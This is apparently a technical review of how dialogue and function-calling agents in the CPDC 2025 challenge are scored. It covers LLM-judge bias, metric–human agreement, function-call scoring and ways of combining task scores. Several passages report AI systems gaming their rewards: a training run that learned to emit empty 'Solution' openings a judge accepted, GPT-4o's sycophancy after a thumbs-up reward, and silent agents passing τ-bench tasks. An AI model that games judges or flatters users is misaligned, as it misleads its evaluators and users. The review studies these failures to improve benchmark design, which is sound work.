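½ [(W_AA − W̄_A)/W̄_A + (W_BB − W̄_B)/W̄_B],

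where W̄_A is the average of the win rates that the two judges give to A's student, and W̄_B is the same for B's. The score is zero if neither judge favours its own student. With Qwen-2.5-14B as the student, it was 27.9% for GPT-4o and Gemini, but only 1.7% for GPT-4o and LLaMA. The bias was stronger when more of the training data was synthetic, and it particularly affected subjective questions, which would include how well a character is acted.

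The challenge results show no sign of the simplest form of leakage. If the official judge was a GPT model, as in *ComperDial*, leakage should have helped the adapter trained on GPT-4.1's replies. That adapter scored lowest of the three, though the differences are only a few thousandths. The scores can't rule out a broader preference for the way commercial models write, because all three adapters would have benefited.

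The three adapters would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could score each one with judges from all three model families and check whether each judge gave a higher score to the adapter related to its own family. To test for a broader stylistic preference, they could rewrite the replies from the original and synthetic versions to the same length and tone without changing their content, then score them again. If the gain disappeared, it came mostly from style.

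Style is part of good persona dialogue, however, so the most important test is a blind comparison in which players talk to the agent trained on the original replies and the one trained on synthetic replies. A separate check would count false statements about the game. The challenge's human evaluation compared different teams' agents, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training replies. Wang and colleagues' Task 2 entry ranked first for knowledge in that evaluation but fourth for response quality.

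### How far automatic scores agree with people

The leaderboard in the first round of the challenge's 2023 edition used a poor target, Word F1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the reference. Wakaki and colleagues later found that its ranking of the 99 systems had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ranking, compared with 0.87 for BLEURT. They note that teams may have designed their agents to raise Word F1. That could have weakened the correlation, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason, because ROUGE, another word-overlap metric, had a correlation of only 0.06 even though it wasn't the target.

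*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports weak results for newer methods too. The contest, part of the dialogue research competition DSTC 12, used 120 conversations between students and six chatbots. The students rated ten qualities, such as empathy, trust and relevance, and entrants submitted metrics to predict those ratings. The best average correlation was 0.168, from the organisers' baseline, a simple prompt for Llama-3-8B. The organisers ignored minus signs when they averaged, and including them lowers the figure to about 0.12. The baseline did better on the overall rating of the conversation, with a correlation of 0.377.

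Every metric in the contest also rated one of the six chatbots, Mistral, more highly than the students did. A developer who chose between chatbots by these scores could easily have picked one that users disliked. The contest allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so its results probably understate how well a large model can judge dialogue.

Larger judges have had mixed results on role-play. In *PersonaEval* (2025), the best LLMs correctly identified which character was speaking in about 69% of cases, compared with 90.8% for people. When all five human annotators in *CPO* (2025) agreed on the better of two role-play dialogues, the best judge picked the same one 73.9% of the time. Newer judges may be considerably better. *From Facts to Insights* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's marks for role-playing agents correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, whose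 own marks correlated at 0.88 with each other.

LLM judges and people disagree partly because people disagree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators rated which of two conversations the user would find more satisfying. They agreed with the LLM judges in 59.0% of ratings but with each other in only 47.4%. When annotators differ this much, no judge can agree closely with all of them, and a low correlation with one person's ratings need not mean the judge is bad.

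Asking the judge more specific questions may help. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) used an LLM to play patients in practice examinations for medical students. On 12 of the dialogues, an LLM judge's marks for naturalness correlated at only 0.08 with the average human marks, though the human raters hardly agreed with each other either. On the examination's checklist, GPT-4o-mini agreed moderately with human evaluators across 67 dialogues, and strongly on the cases without documents to analyse. The samples are small, but the result fits the case of Zara, where it is easier to judge whether she said that quests pay only in gold than whether she was immersive.

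A judge that is good enough for a leaderboard can still be a poor source of rewards. Wakaki and colleagues' judge agreed with people much better on averages, which are what a leaderboard compares, than on single replies. GRPO compares a handful of replies to the same prompt, so the judge has to get the differences between individual replies right. Gehrmann makes a similar point about training methods that learn from pairs of answers, and recommends testing reward models on individual comparisons. The correlations in these studies don't show how a judge performs after a model has trained against it.

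A larger or newer judge isn't necessarily safer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that collapsed when the model stopped solving problems and wrote only empty openings such as "Solution", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct. In later tests, GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation up to 35% of the time. Larger judges were often easier to fool, and having the judge reason first or vote several times did not reliably help.

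Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 meaningless openings, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data, and its error rate on such answers fell almost to zero. Lyu and colleagues found that some judges already accept almost none of them. These tests used questions with a correct answer. In persona dialogue, a lone colon would presumably score badly as a shopkeeper's reply, and the comparable danger is a reply that sounds good but gives the player little or no true information.

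### When users supply the reward

Feedback from real users can have the same problem as an LLM judge. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

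The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted set of rewards, and it believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably increased the sycophancy further. This is OpenAI's early assessment, and the company gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

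OpenAI's automatic tests and an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model, had both produced good results. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update based on the other results, which it later called the wrong decision.

Huang and colleagues' official score and OpenAI's A/B test were both meant to catch problems that earlier measures had missed. The official score could do this because it differed from the reward. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, which were close to the signal OpenAI had just added to training. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, collecting the same kind of rating from more users won't expose the flattery. The testers' unease was a more independent signal, and OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over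 such concerns even when the A/B test results are good.

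## How the function score can be raised without better task execution

The Function score in CPDC 2025 compares an agent's calls with an annotator's, so it doesn't measure whether the player got what they asked for. AIcrowd held no human evaluation for Task 1, so nobody checked that separately. An agent can gain points by learning the annotators' habits, and it can lose points if it helps the player using calls that differ from the annotator's.

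The training examples that Minari and colleagues reprint give an idea of these habits. For the question about a weapon's attack power and its use in misty weather, the reference calls are check_attack and check_description. The game also has a broader lookup, check_basic_info, which may return both facts. In Nuriyev's sword example, a single call returns the attack value along with other facts. An agent that used the broader lookup might answer both parts of the question without matching either function name.

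Search arguments depend even more on the annotator. One player complains that daggers are poor when visibility is low and asks for something for a magic user. The reference argument is three phrases separated by vertical bars, one of which mentions night missions, though the player's line doesn't. AIcrowd accepts values with a similar meaning, which reduces this problem but doesn't help an agent that chose a different function.

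### Marks for doing nothing

AIcrowd describes the Function score in words and gives no formula. Huang and colleagues wrote one for their GRPO training, intending it to mirror the official metric. A call is correct if its name and arguments match a reference call, and each reference call can match only once. If the agent makes n calls, the reference has g and c are correct, then

precision P = c / max(1, n)

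recall R = c / max(1, g)

reward r = 2PR / max(1, P + R).

Precision (P) is the share of the agent's calls that were right, and recall (R) is the share of the reference calls that it made. The usual way to combine them is the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). Huang and colleagues use the same formula but don't let the denominator go below 1, so their reward is lower than F1 when most of the calls are wrong or missing. For example, if the reference has four calls and the agent makes two, one of them correct, F1 is 0.33 but the reward is 0.25.

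In the misty-weather example, an agent that calls only check_attack gets 0.67 for looking up half of what the player wanted, while one that calls check_basic_info gets 0, even if that call returns all of it.

When the reference has no calls, the reward is 1 if the agent makes none and 0 if it makes any. This rule is reasonable, since a receptionist who starts a quest when the player has only said good evening has made a mistake. But it also rewards an agent that never calls a function. According to AIcrowd, Task 1 turns require function calls only in some situations. If 4 of 10 turns need no call, such an agent scores 0.4.

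Another agent might get 2 of the other 6 turns right and make needless calls on 2 of the 4 that needed no call. It would also score 0.4, even though it helped the player twice and the silent agent never did. If the needless calls were harmless lookups, most players would prefer the second agent.

The rule also affects when it pays to make a call. Suppose a turn needs one call with probability p, and the agent would write that call correctly with probability q. Calling earns pq on average and staying silent earns 1 − p, so calling is better only if

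p > 1/(1 + q).

When q is 0.5, the agent should call only if it is more than two-thirds sure that a call is necessary. A game designer would probably want a lower threshold for looking up a price, which does the player no harm, and a higher one for selling an item.

Nothing indicates that Huang and colleagues' models learned to avoid function calls. The models' official Task 1 scores rose after training, and an agent that looked nothing up would probably have lost BLEURT points as well. Nuriyev's own tests could have revealed such avoidance, because he counted right and wrong decisions separately for turns that needed a call and turns that didn't.

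Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UniToolCall*, do the opposite and give an agent that makes no calls a score of zero. Their benchmark combines seven existing ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 390,000 examples. On single-turn conversations with 20 functions to choose from, it scored 93.0% on Strict Precision, higher than GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3 Flash Preview or Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which ran without extended reasoning. But Strict Precision checks only the function names and the number of calls, so an agent that looked up the price of the wrong sword would pass.

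Liang and colleagues score arguments separately, with a strict measure and a flexible one. The flexible measure accepts a call with the right function name if its word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) is at least 0.7. This helps when an agent leaves "the" out of a quest's name. But if the measure compares only the text of the argument, "a reliable weapon for day missions" would match "a reliable weapon for night missions", because five of the six words are the same.

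### How often the calls matched

Ruangtanusak and colleagues, whose rule-based prompt raised their Task 1 score considerably, also compared the calls it produced with the reference calls in the training data:

| | Exact match | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Function names | 30.8% | 71.4% |
| Arguments | 23.1% | 64.3% |

An exact match requires the function name and all the arguments to agree with the reference, but partial credit requires only one function or argument to match. Ruangtanusak and colleagues conclude that the model often picks the right function but has trouble with the arguments, and that much of the Task 1 improvement came from partly correct calls.

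The second conclusion doesn't follow from these figures. They were published only for the best prompt, so they can't be compared with results for other prompts, and some of the Task 1 improvement may have come from BLEURT. The sample also seems to have been very small. The exact-match figures correspond to 4 and 3 cases out of 13, and the partial-credit figures to 10 and 9 out of 14. With 4 successes in 13, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 58%.

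With the same model, Buakhaw and colleagues got 71.4% exact matches on function names. One possible reason for the difference is that Ruangtanusak and colleagues told their agent to make at most one function call per turn. A single call can earn partial credit, but it can't exactly match a reference answer that has two. They describe this limit as the API track's policy, but the track limited calls to the language model, and some turns have two function calls in the reference answers.

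An agent can also earn partial credit for a task it fails. If a player wants to buy the Long Bow and the agent only checks its price, the agent may still earn credit for the correct item name, even though the player doesn't get the bow.

Local checks of this kind can predict the official score poorly. On the challenge's separate sample file, Buakhaw and colleagues got their best argument accuracy, 42.9%, from a prompt with sample function arguments, compared with 36.4% from the prompt they eventually relied on. On the leaderboard, the first prompt scored 0.430 on Task 1 and the second scored 0.586.

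### Did the new calls help the player?

Ruangtanusak and colleagues give two examples of how their rules changed the agent's behaviour. In one, a player asks about the Hunter's Bow and how strong it is. With the earlier prompt, the agent called check_basic_info and check_attack, then replied that the bow was light, easy to handle and had an attack of 8. With the new prompt, it called only check_basic_info and replied that the bow was light and rapid-firing, with attack power "well-suited for quick hunts".

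They call the new reply more natural and informative, but it no longer answers the player's second question. The lookup may not have returned the attack value. Or, if check_basic_info does return it, as Nuriyev's sword example suggests it might, the agent had the number and left it out. In that case, merging the calls was harmless and the mistake was in the reply.

The example does not include the reference calls. Under Huang and colleagues' formula, the change could have raised or lowered the reward, depending on what the annotator chose:

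| Possible reference | Two calls (before) | One call (after) |
|---|---|---|
| check_basic_info | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| check_basic_info and check_attack | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| check_attack and check_description | 0.50 | 0.00 |

In all three rows, the player gets the number before the change but not after it. The reward goes up only in the first row, where the agent would gain points for a less useful turn.

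The other example is the request to join the Commercial Escort quest. The agent used to accept it without any function call. It now looks up the quest before confirming, but the lookup doesn't sign the player up. In the examples that Minari and colleagues reprint, joining a quest takes several turns. The reference call is `select_request_confirm` when the player first chooses a quest, `select` when the player confirms the choice, and `start` when the player is ready to begin. The agent made none of these calls, so its confirmation was as false as the earlier acceptance. The new version's one advantage is that the agent has the quest's details and could warn the player about its difficulty, for example, though it didn't do so in the published reply.

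The action-first rule helps explain this behaviour, because a lookup satisfies it as well as a sign-up does. In their limitations section, Ruangtanusak and colleagues acknowledge that the one-call policy "may underserve" turns that need several functions. The function-calling prompt is also inconsistent, since it gives the agent only one chance to call a function but sets a hard cap of four.

A strict comparison would mark check_basic_info as wrong here, assuming the annotator followed the usual sequence, so reference matching does not cause the false confirmation. But the comparison would count this error the same as a wrong lookup. An agent that gets three lookups right and then fails to call sell averages 0.75 over the four turns, even though the player leaves without a weapon.

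### Correcting calls after the model writes them

Huang and colleagues' code for correcting function calls can be seen as good engineering or as fitting the annotation. Its checks on arguments are the easiest to defend as good engineering, since software often rejects a value in the wrong format and a shopkeeper can't look up an item that doesn't exist. These corrections would help a player even without a leaderboard.

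Merging lookups is more ambiguous. Suppose the agent checks a sword's price, attack and basic information, but the reference includes only the basic information lookup. Precision is one third, recall is 1 and the reward is 0.5. If the code keeps only check_basic_info, the reward doubles to 1. When that lookup also returns the price and attack, the player notices no difference, except perhaps a slightly faster reply. The higher reward then reflects a closer match to the annotator's habits. In a game where each lookup used up money or time, the same change would be a real improvement.

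One could separate these effects by running the original and corrected calls in the game and comparing what they return or change. A correction that turns a failed lookup into a successful one has improved the agent, while one that raises the score without changing the results has only made the call match the annotation. Huang and colleagues report the effect of all their changes together, so we can't tell from their scores how much of the gain came from each kind of correction.

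Training data can also be fitted to the annotation. Nuriyev says he kept the structure of the original conversations in his synthetic ones partly because he worried that straying too far would lower his score on the private test. But he also changed function names, for example from check_price to lookup_pricing, so the model had to read the list of available functions and could not just memorise the usual ones. That should help it in other games too.

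The extra data raised the Task 1 score of Qwen3-14B by 0.03 to 0.04, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B from about 0.5 to just over 0.6. An untrained Qwen3-14B scored 0.457 with the organisers' starter code, though the prompts and test rounds may have differed. Since the smaller model has only an eighth of the parameters, it probably learned how this particular shop and guild work rather than becoming better at using functions in general. That would be useful to a studio building this game, but the score is weak evidence of how the model would do in another one. Wang and colleagues also noticed that Task 1 results correlated closely with the training data, more so than Task 2 results.

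### Checking the outcome instead of the calls

Another approach is to score what the agent's calls changed rather than which calls it made. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays a customer, and the agent has a set of functions and must follow company rules. At the end of the conversation, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. An agent that checks a booking in an unusual way isn't penalized if it makes the right change. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks.

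This approach doesn't require an agent to match an annotator's choice of lookups, but an agent can still score well without doing the work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench ask for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The database should stay unchanged in these tasks, so an agent that returns only empty responses passes all of them. That agent scores 38%, while a GPT-4o agent scores 35%. On the retail tasks, the empty-response agent scores only 6%.

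Refusing to change the ticket is correct, but a good agent would also look up the booking, apply the rules and explain the refusal. The final database is the same if the agent does nothing. Yao and colleagues also measure reliability by whether an agent succeeds on every repeated attempt, but this wouldn't expose the silent agent, which passes the same 38% of airline tasks each time.

Zhu and colleagues found a second shortcut in 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks. In these tasks, the benchmark checks whether a piece of database text appears anywhere in the agent's reply, so an agent that pastes in the whole database passes.

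Of the ten popular benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined, seven had problems with their tasks and seven with how they judged success. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, the LLM judge accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A". Errors can also make agents look worse than they are. In the browser section of OSWorld, changes to websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

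Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers accept every final state that a successful agent could reach, check for unwanted changes elsewhere, and choose goals that an agent can't reach through trivial changes. Their figures apply to the benchmark versions they tested in 2025, and later releases may have fixed some of the problems.

Checking the final state would suit only part of CPDC 2025. Of the ten example turns that Minari and colleagues reprint, five need only lookups, which change nothing in the game, so a silent agent would pass all five. They picked the examples for variety, so the real proportion may differ. For these turns, it would be better to check whether the reply contains the facts the player asked for, without many irrelevant ones. Checking the final state works well for sales and quests, and would have caught the false confirmation in the Commercial Escort example.

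τ²-bench, a 2025 successor, lets the simulated user act as well. Buakhaw and colleagues describe it as closer to technical support, where the customer has to carry out some of the steps, and note that models do much worse in this setting. The agent's explanations can then affect the outcome, since a customer who misunderstands them may press the wrong button. This makes some dialogue failures visible in the task score, though it still wouldn't show whether the agent stayed in character.

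The newest benchmark in this family, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), tests the developer. A coding agent must build a customer-service agent using a company's records and existing code, with a client to consult and a spending limit. The benchmark then scores the finished agent on simulated users that the coding agent hasn't seen. The coding agents searched the records superficially, told the client almost nothing and tended to submit the first design that ran. A CPDC team has a similar task, but has no client to ask what good service means.

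### The Berkeley leaderboard's new weights

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the source of the BFCL scores in earlier sections, combines both kinds of test. According to *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025), it checks whether individual calls are structured correctly, whether a model avoids making a call when no function fits, and how the model handles longer tasks in which earlier actions affect later ones. Leading models did very well on single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory and long tasks.

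Version 4, from July 2025, changed the weights in the overall score. EvalScope, a toolkit that runs the benchmark, gives the formula:

Overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × hallucination.

The agentic part covers web search and memory. The live and non-live parts test ordinary function calls, and the hallucination part tests whether a model avoids calling a function when none is suitable. LLM Reference's *BFCL* page still listed version 4 as current on 26 October 2026, with scores from 7.2 to 77.5 for 56 model variants.

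Ordinary function calls make up only a fifth of the score. A developer who raises both the live and non-live results by 10 points gains 2 points overall, while the same rise in the agentic part adds 4. This weighting reduces the reward for perfecting single calls, where leading models had little room to improve.

The weights can also change which model looks better. Suppose model A scores 30 on the agentic part, 40 on multi-turn, 80 on live, 90 on non-live and 90 on hallucination, while model B scores 60, 50, 70, 80 and 70 on the same parts. With equal weights, both average 66. With version 4's weights, A scores 50 and B scores 61. B is probably the better choice for long tasks, but A makes fewer mistakes on single calls and is better at avoiding unnecessary ones, which may matter more for a shopkeeper who spends much of the day chatting.

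A model that never called a function could get full marks on the hallucination part, but that would add only 10 points out of 100 to its overall score. EvalScope's list includes two tests in which the model should not call a function, while a related test, live_relevance, apparently for cases where it should, doesn't count towards the final score.

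## Scoring rules that limit compensation between abilities

New weights, like those in version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard, change how large a gain in one ability is needed to make up for a loss in another, but they still allow this compensation. Adding up ranks instead of scores, as AIcrowd did for its finalists, also allows it. Some other rules limit compensation and a few prevent it, but they all have drawbacks.

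The table applies four rules to real pairs of scores for Task 1 (function calling) and Task 2 (dialogue). The Qwen3-14B scores are from before and after Wang and colleagues trained the model on function calls, and the gpt-4o-mini scores are from Ruangtanusak and colleagues. The last row is an invented agent with lopsided scores. The two teams competed in different tracks, so comparisons between their scores only illustrate the arithmetic.

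| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before function-call training | 0.478 | 0.595 | 0.536 | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.478 |
| Qwen3-14B after function-call training | 0.536 | 0.588 | 0.562 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.536 |
| gpt-4o-mini, rule-based prompt | 0.531 | 0.611 | 0.571 | 0.570 | 0.568 | 0.531 |
| gpt-4o-mini, improved role prompt | 0.448 | 0.617 | 0.533 | 0.526 | 0.519 | 0.448 |
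| Invented agent | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

### Separate scores and weighted averages

An organiser can publish the two scores, a for Task 1 and b for Task 2, without a total. Readers can then see that training Qwen3-14B on function calls raised its Task 1 score by 0.058 and lowered its Task 2 score by 0.007. But a competition with prizes needs a winner, and readers who want a single number will probably calculate the plain average themselves.

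In a weighted average, wa + (1 − w)b, the weights at least make explicit how much a gain in one ability offsets a loss in the other. Anyone can also check how much a ranking depends on the weights. The trained Qwen3-14B beats the untrained one unless dialogue has more than 89% of the weight, so a studio could prefer the trained version without settling on exact weights. The choice between the untrained Qwen3-14B and the improved role prompt is much less clear, because their ranking changes once dialogue has more than 58% of the weight.

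The drawback of a plain average is that it doesn't limit compensation. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) works out the easiest way to reach the top of such an average by training for particular tests. The developer starts with the test whose score could rise most and works down the list until the gains add up to the gap in the average times the number of tests. The improved role prompt trails the rule-based prompt by 0.0385 on average, so it needs a total gain of 0.077 across the two tasks, all of which can come from Task 1.

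### Geometric and harmonic means

The geometric mean of two scores is √(ab) and the harmonic mean is 2ab/(a + b). If M is the plain average and d is half the gap between the scores, then

geometric mean = √(M² − d²) ≈ M − d²/(2M)

harmonic mean = M − d²/M.

The penalty grows with the square of the gap, so it is tiny when the scores are close. For the trained Qwen3-14B, d is 0.026 and the geometric mean is 0.0006 below the average. For the invented agent, d is 0.30 and the geometric mean is 0.08 below the average. The harmonic mean lowers the score by about twice as much.

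Neither the plain average nor the geometric mean would have protected dialogue in the challenge, and the geometric mean would have rewarded neglecting it slightly more. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make long videos, points out that under a geometric mean an improvement to the weaker score counts for more. In all four real systems the weaker score is Task 1. Starting from the untrained Qwen3-14B, a small gain in Task 1 offsets a fall in Task 2 that is 0.595/0.478, or 1.24, times as large, whereas under the plain average it offsets only an equal fall. Function-call training therefore raises the geometric mean by 0.028, compared with 0.026 for the plain average.

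The choice of mean also seems to matter little for ordinary rankings. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle long texts, ranked 26 models by the harmonic mean of three scores. Rankings by the average and the geometric mean correlated with this ranking at 0.995 or higher, and no model moved more than three places. (For scores of 90, 90 and 30, ATLAS gives a harmonic mean of 50.6, but its own formula gives 54.) *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) compared prompting strategies under four scoring rules and found the same top three each time.

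This is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that are good at one thing are often good at related things. Their scores are therefore fairly balanced, and every mean ranks them in much the same order. Gaming one component produces lopsided scores, which different means rank differently. In the table above, the invented agent has the highest average of the five systems but the lowest geometric mean.

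*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how economically organisations use AI, suggests calculating both means and looking at where they differ. A large difference is a sign that a good average relies on strong components making up for a weak one. An organiser could run this check with little effort and without changing the official formula.

### The minimum

A stricter rule counts only the lower score, min(a, b). A gain in the stronger ability then can't make up for a loss in the weaker one, and the result improves only if the weaker ability does.

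The minimum counts only the lowest task score. For the four real systems, that is the Task 1 score, so dialogue has no influence. The trained Qwen3-14B ranks first because it scores 0.005 higher than the rule-based prompt on Task 1, although it scores 0.023 lower on Task 2. Its Task 2 score could fall from 0.588 to 0.536 without changing the result.

All four rules in the table belong to one family, the power means:

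((aᵖ + bᵖ)/2)^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 gives the average, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches −∞. Lowering p penalises imbalance more. A model with perfect accuracy and 10% efficiency scores 0.55 with the average, 0.18 with the harmonic mean and 0.14 with p = −2. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) chose the harmonic mean because, it argues, no other smooth mean of this general kind penalises imbalance more, but any p below −1 does. The right value of p depends on how much of one ability players would give up for more of the other.

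### Zeros, scales and the Human Development Index

With a geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving the other. Such ratios make sense only if a score of zero means a complete absence of the ability. A Function score of zero comes close to this, because it means that no call matched. The meaning of zero on the judge's scale depends on how the organiser converts the 1-to-5 marks.

Suppose agent X has a Function score of 0.80 and an average mark of 2.0 from the judge, while agent Y has 0.50 and 2.8. If the organiser converts a mark s to (s − 1)/4, the geometric mean puts Y ahead, 0.474 to 0.447. If the organiser uses s/5, X is ahead, 0.566 to 0.529. The plain average puts X ahead with either conversion. BLEURT is even harder to use in a geometric mean, because its last step is a linear formula that doesn't make zero mean a worthless reply or rule out negative scores.

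Multiplying every score on one component by the same number, on the other hand, doesn't change a ranking by the geometric mean. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) therefore uses the geometric mean to combine the energy that models use on seven benchmarks, so that a longer benchmark doesn't dominate. Energy has a true zero, and the study uses the plain average for the benchmark scores.

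The scales still need to be comparable in the sense that a 10% difference should mean about as much on one task as on the other. Among the four real systems, the best Task 1 score is 20% above the worst, while the best Task 2 score is only 5% above the worst, so Task 1 still mostly determines the ranking. Comparable scales matter even more for the harmonic mean and the minimum, because multiplying one component by a constant can change which score is lower.

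The best-known dispute over these choices concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses to compare countries. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income, and converts each to a scale from 0 to 1 by

(value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum),

with income in logarithms. UNDP averaged the three until 2010 and then switched to the geometric mean. It argued that poor performance in one dimension would now show directly and that the dimensions would no longer be perfect substitutes.

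Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, objected that the change had greatly reduced the implicit weight of long life in poor countries compared with rich ones. Zimbabwe had the lowest HDI in 2010, 0.14. Its income per person was $176, just above the minimum of $163, so its income index was about 0.01. Ravallion calculated that life expectancy in Zimbabwe would have to reach 154 years for its HDI to match that of the next country, the Democratic Republic of Congo, at 0.24.

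In *Recasting Human Development Measures*, Anand (2018) recommends going back to the average and adds that the geometric mean can hide progress. If a country's three indices are 0.5, 0.4 and 0, raising the 0.5 to 0.8 leaves the geometric mean at zero, while the average rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Under a geometric mean, a game agent whose function calls all fail would get no credit for better acting, and its developers would be unable to see the improvement from the total.

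Much of Zimbabwe's result depended on the income level UNDP had set as zero on the income index. With a minimum income of $100 and everything else unchanged, Zimbabwe's income index would have been about 0.08 and its HDI about 0.27, nearly double. Under the plain average, the same change would have added only 0.02 to its HDI.

Researchers also disagreed about whether the new formula's effect on Africa counted against it. Two other critics, Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi, argued that the formula made Africa look much worse than it should. Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, replied for UNDP that a method should be judged by whether it makes sense, not by which region it makes look worse. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), from a development institute at New York University, answered that the change of formula alone had sharply lowered the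 scores of countries that already scored low, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Rodríguez is right that an unwelcome ranking doesn't refute a formula, but Ravallion's objection is to the trade-offs. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the type of index Ravallion preferred has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produces less sensible rankings.

UNDP has kept the geometric mean. In its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), it defends the minimum values as "natural zeros", noting, for example, that no country in the twentieth century had a life expectancy below 20 years. Within the education index, UNDP averages the schooling adults have had and the schooling children can expect, because it considers substitution between them reasonable. A dialogue benchmark could similarly allow compensation between two measures of reply quality but limit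 it between dialogue and function calls.

Benchmark makers often replace zeros with a small constant, and the size of that constant greatly affects the score. If an agent scores 0.90 on one ability and 0 on the other, a replacement value of 0.01 gives a geometric mean of 0.095, while the 0.000000001 used in *The Token Efficiency Index* gives 0.00003.

### Floors and tolerances

A floor sets a minimum L for one ability's score, b, and ranks only the systems with b ≥ L, either by the other score, a, or by the average. It is easy to explain, and unlike the geometric mean and the minimum, it can protect dialogue even when dialogue is the higher of the two scores. Liang and colleagues combined a floor with an average to filter their synthetic training data. A language model scored each single-turn example from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and they kept only the examples with an average of at least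 8 and no score below 4.

An obvious floor is the dialogue score of the version already in use. For Qwen3-14B that is 0.595, so the trained version fails with 0.588. It is rejected despite a Task 1 gain of 0.058, because of a 0.007 drop in dialogue that may be noise. A floor without tolerance is too strict in general, since a change that leaves dialogue as good as before has about a 50% chance of scoring lower. A team could also resubmit such an agent until it passed, and with three attempts it would have an 88% chance of passing at least once.

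The size of the tolerance depends on how noisy the test is. If both versions answer the same n dialogues, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

SE = σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n),

where σ and ρ are the standard deviation and correlation from the earlier calculation of sample sizes. A floor at

L = b_old − 1.645 × SE

wrongly rejects an unchanged agent only 5% of the time. The trouble is that a small, noisy test then gives a very low floor and lets real losses through.

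The alternative is to make the team show that any loss is small. Let Δ be the largest real loss that the studio would accept. The new version passes only if its score is at least

L = b_old − Δ + 1.645 × SE.

Medical researchers use this approach, known as a non-inferiority test, to check that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one. For a game, Δ could be a tenth of a grade on the judge's five-point scale, which is 0.0125 on Task 2 if BLEURT doesn't change. With the same guesses as before (σ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.8), the floors are:

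| Shared dialogues | Floor that allows for noise | Floor that requires proof of a small loss |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.570 | 0.607 |
| 400 | 0.587 | 0.590 |
| 1,000 | 0.590 | 0.587 |

With 40 or 400 dialogues, the trained Qwen3-14B passes the floor that allows for noise and fails the one that requires proof. With 1,000, it would fail the first and pass the second, because the drop of 0.007 would be too large to attribute to chance but small enough for the studio to accept. The proof requirement is therefore the better rule for a studio that can run a large test. A small team can't use it, because with 40 dialogues a new version would have to score well above the old one to pass.

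A team without scores for each dialogue needs a rougher tolerance. The four closely related versions of Wang and colleagues' function-call adapter scored from 0.586 to 0.592 on Task 2, so a tolerance much below 0.006 might separate them mostly by luck. With a tolerance of 0.01, the floor would be 0.585 and all four would pass. Gholami and colleagues, who scored the dialogues of tool-using agents, are similarly cautious about small gaps in the second decimal place of their rubric scores, because their judge can give only five marks.

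Small losses within a tolerance can also add up. If a team compares each release only with the previous one, ten releases that each lose 0.007 lower the Task 2 score from 0.595 to 0.525 without exceeding a tolerance of 0.01. Comparing every release with one fixed version avoids this. A floor still gives no reason to improve dialogue above it, so a team that ranks agents by function calls alone may let the dialogue score fall to that floor.

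### Success in the same dialogue

None of these rules shows whether an agent can do both jobs in one conversation. Suppose it makes the right calls in 70% of dialogues and stays in character in 70%. It may do both in anything from 40% to 70% of them, or 49% if the two are independent. A rule that gives credit only for doing both measures this directly:

J = (1/N) Σ fᵢpᵢ,

where fᵢ is 1 if the calls in dialogue i are right, pᵢ is 1 if the agent stays in character, and both are otherwise 0. Nobody can calculate J from the challenge's scores, because Task 1 and Task 2 use different conversations and the persona judge never sees a reply that follows a lookup.

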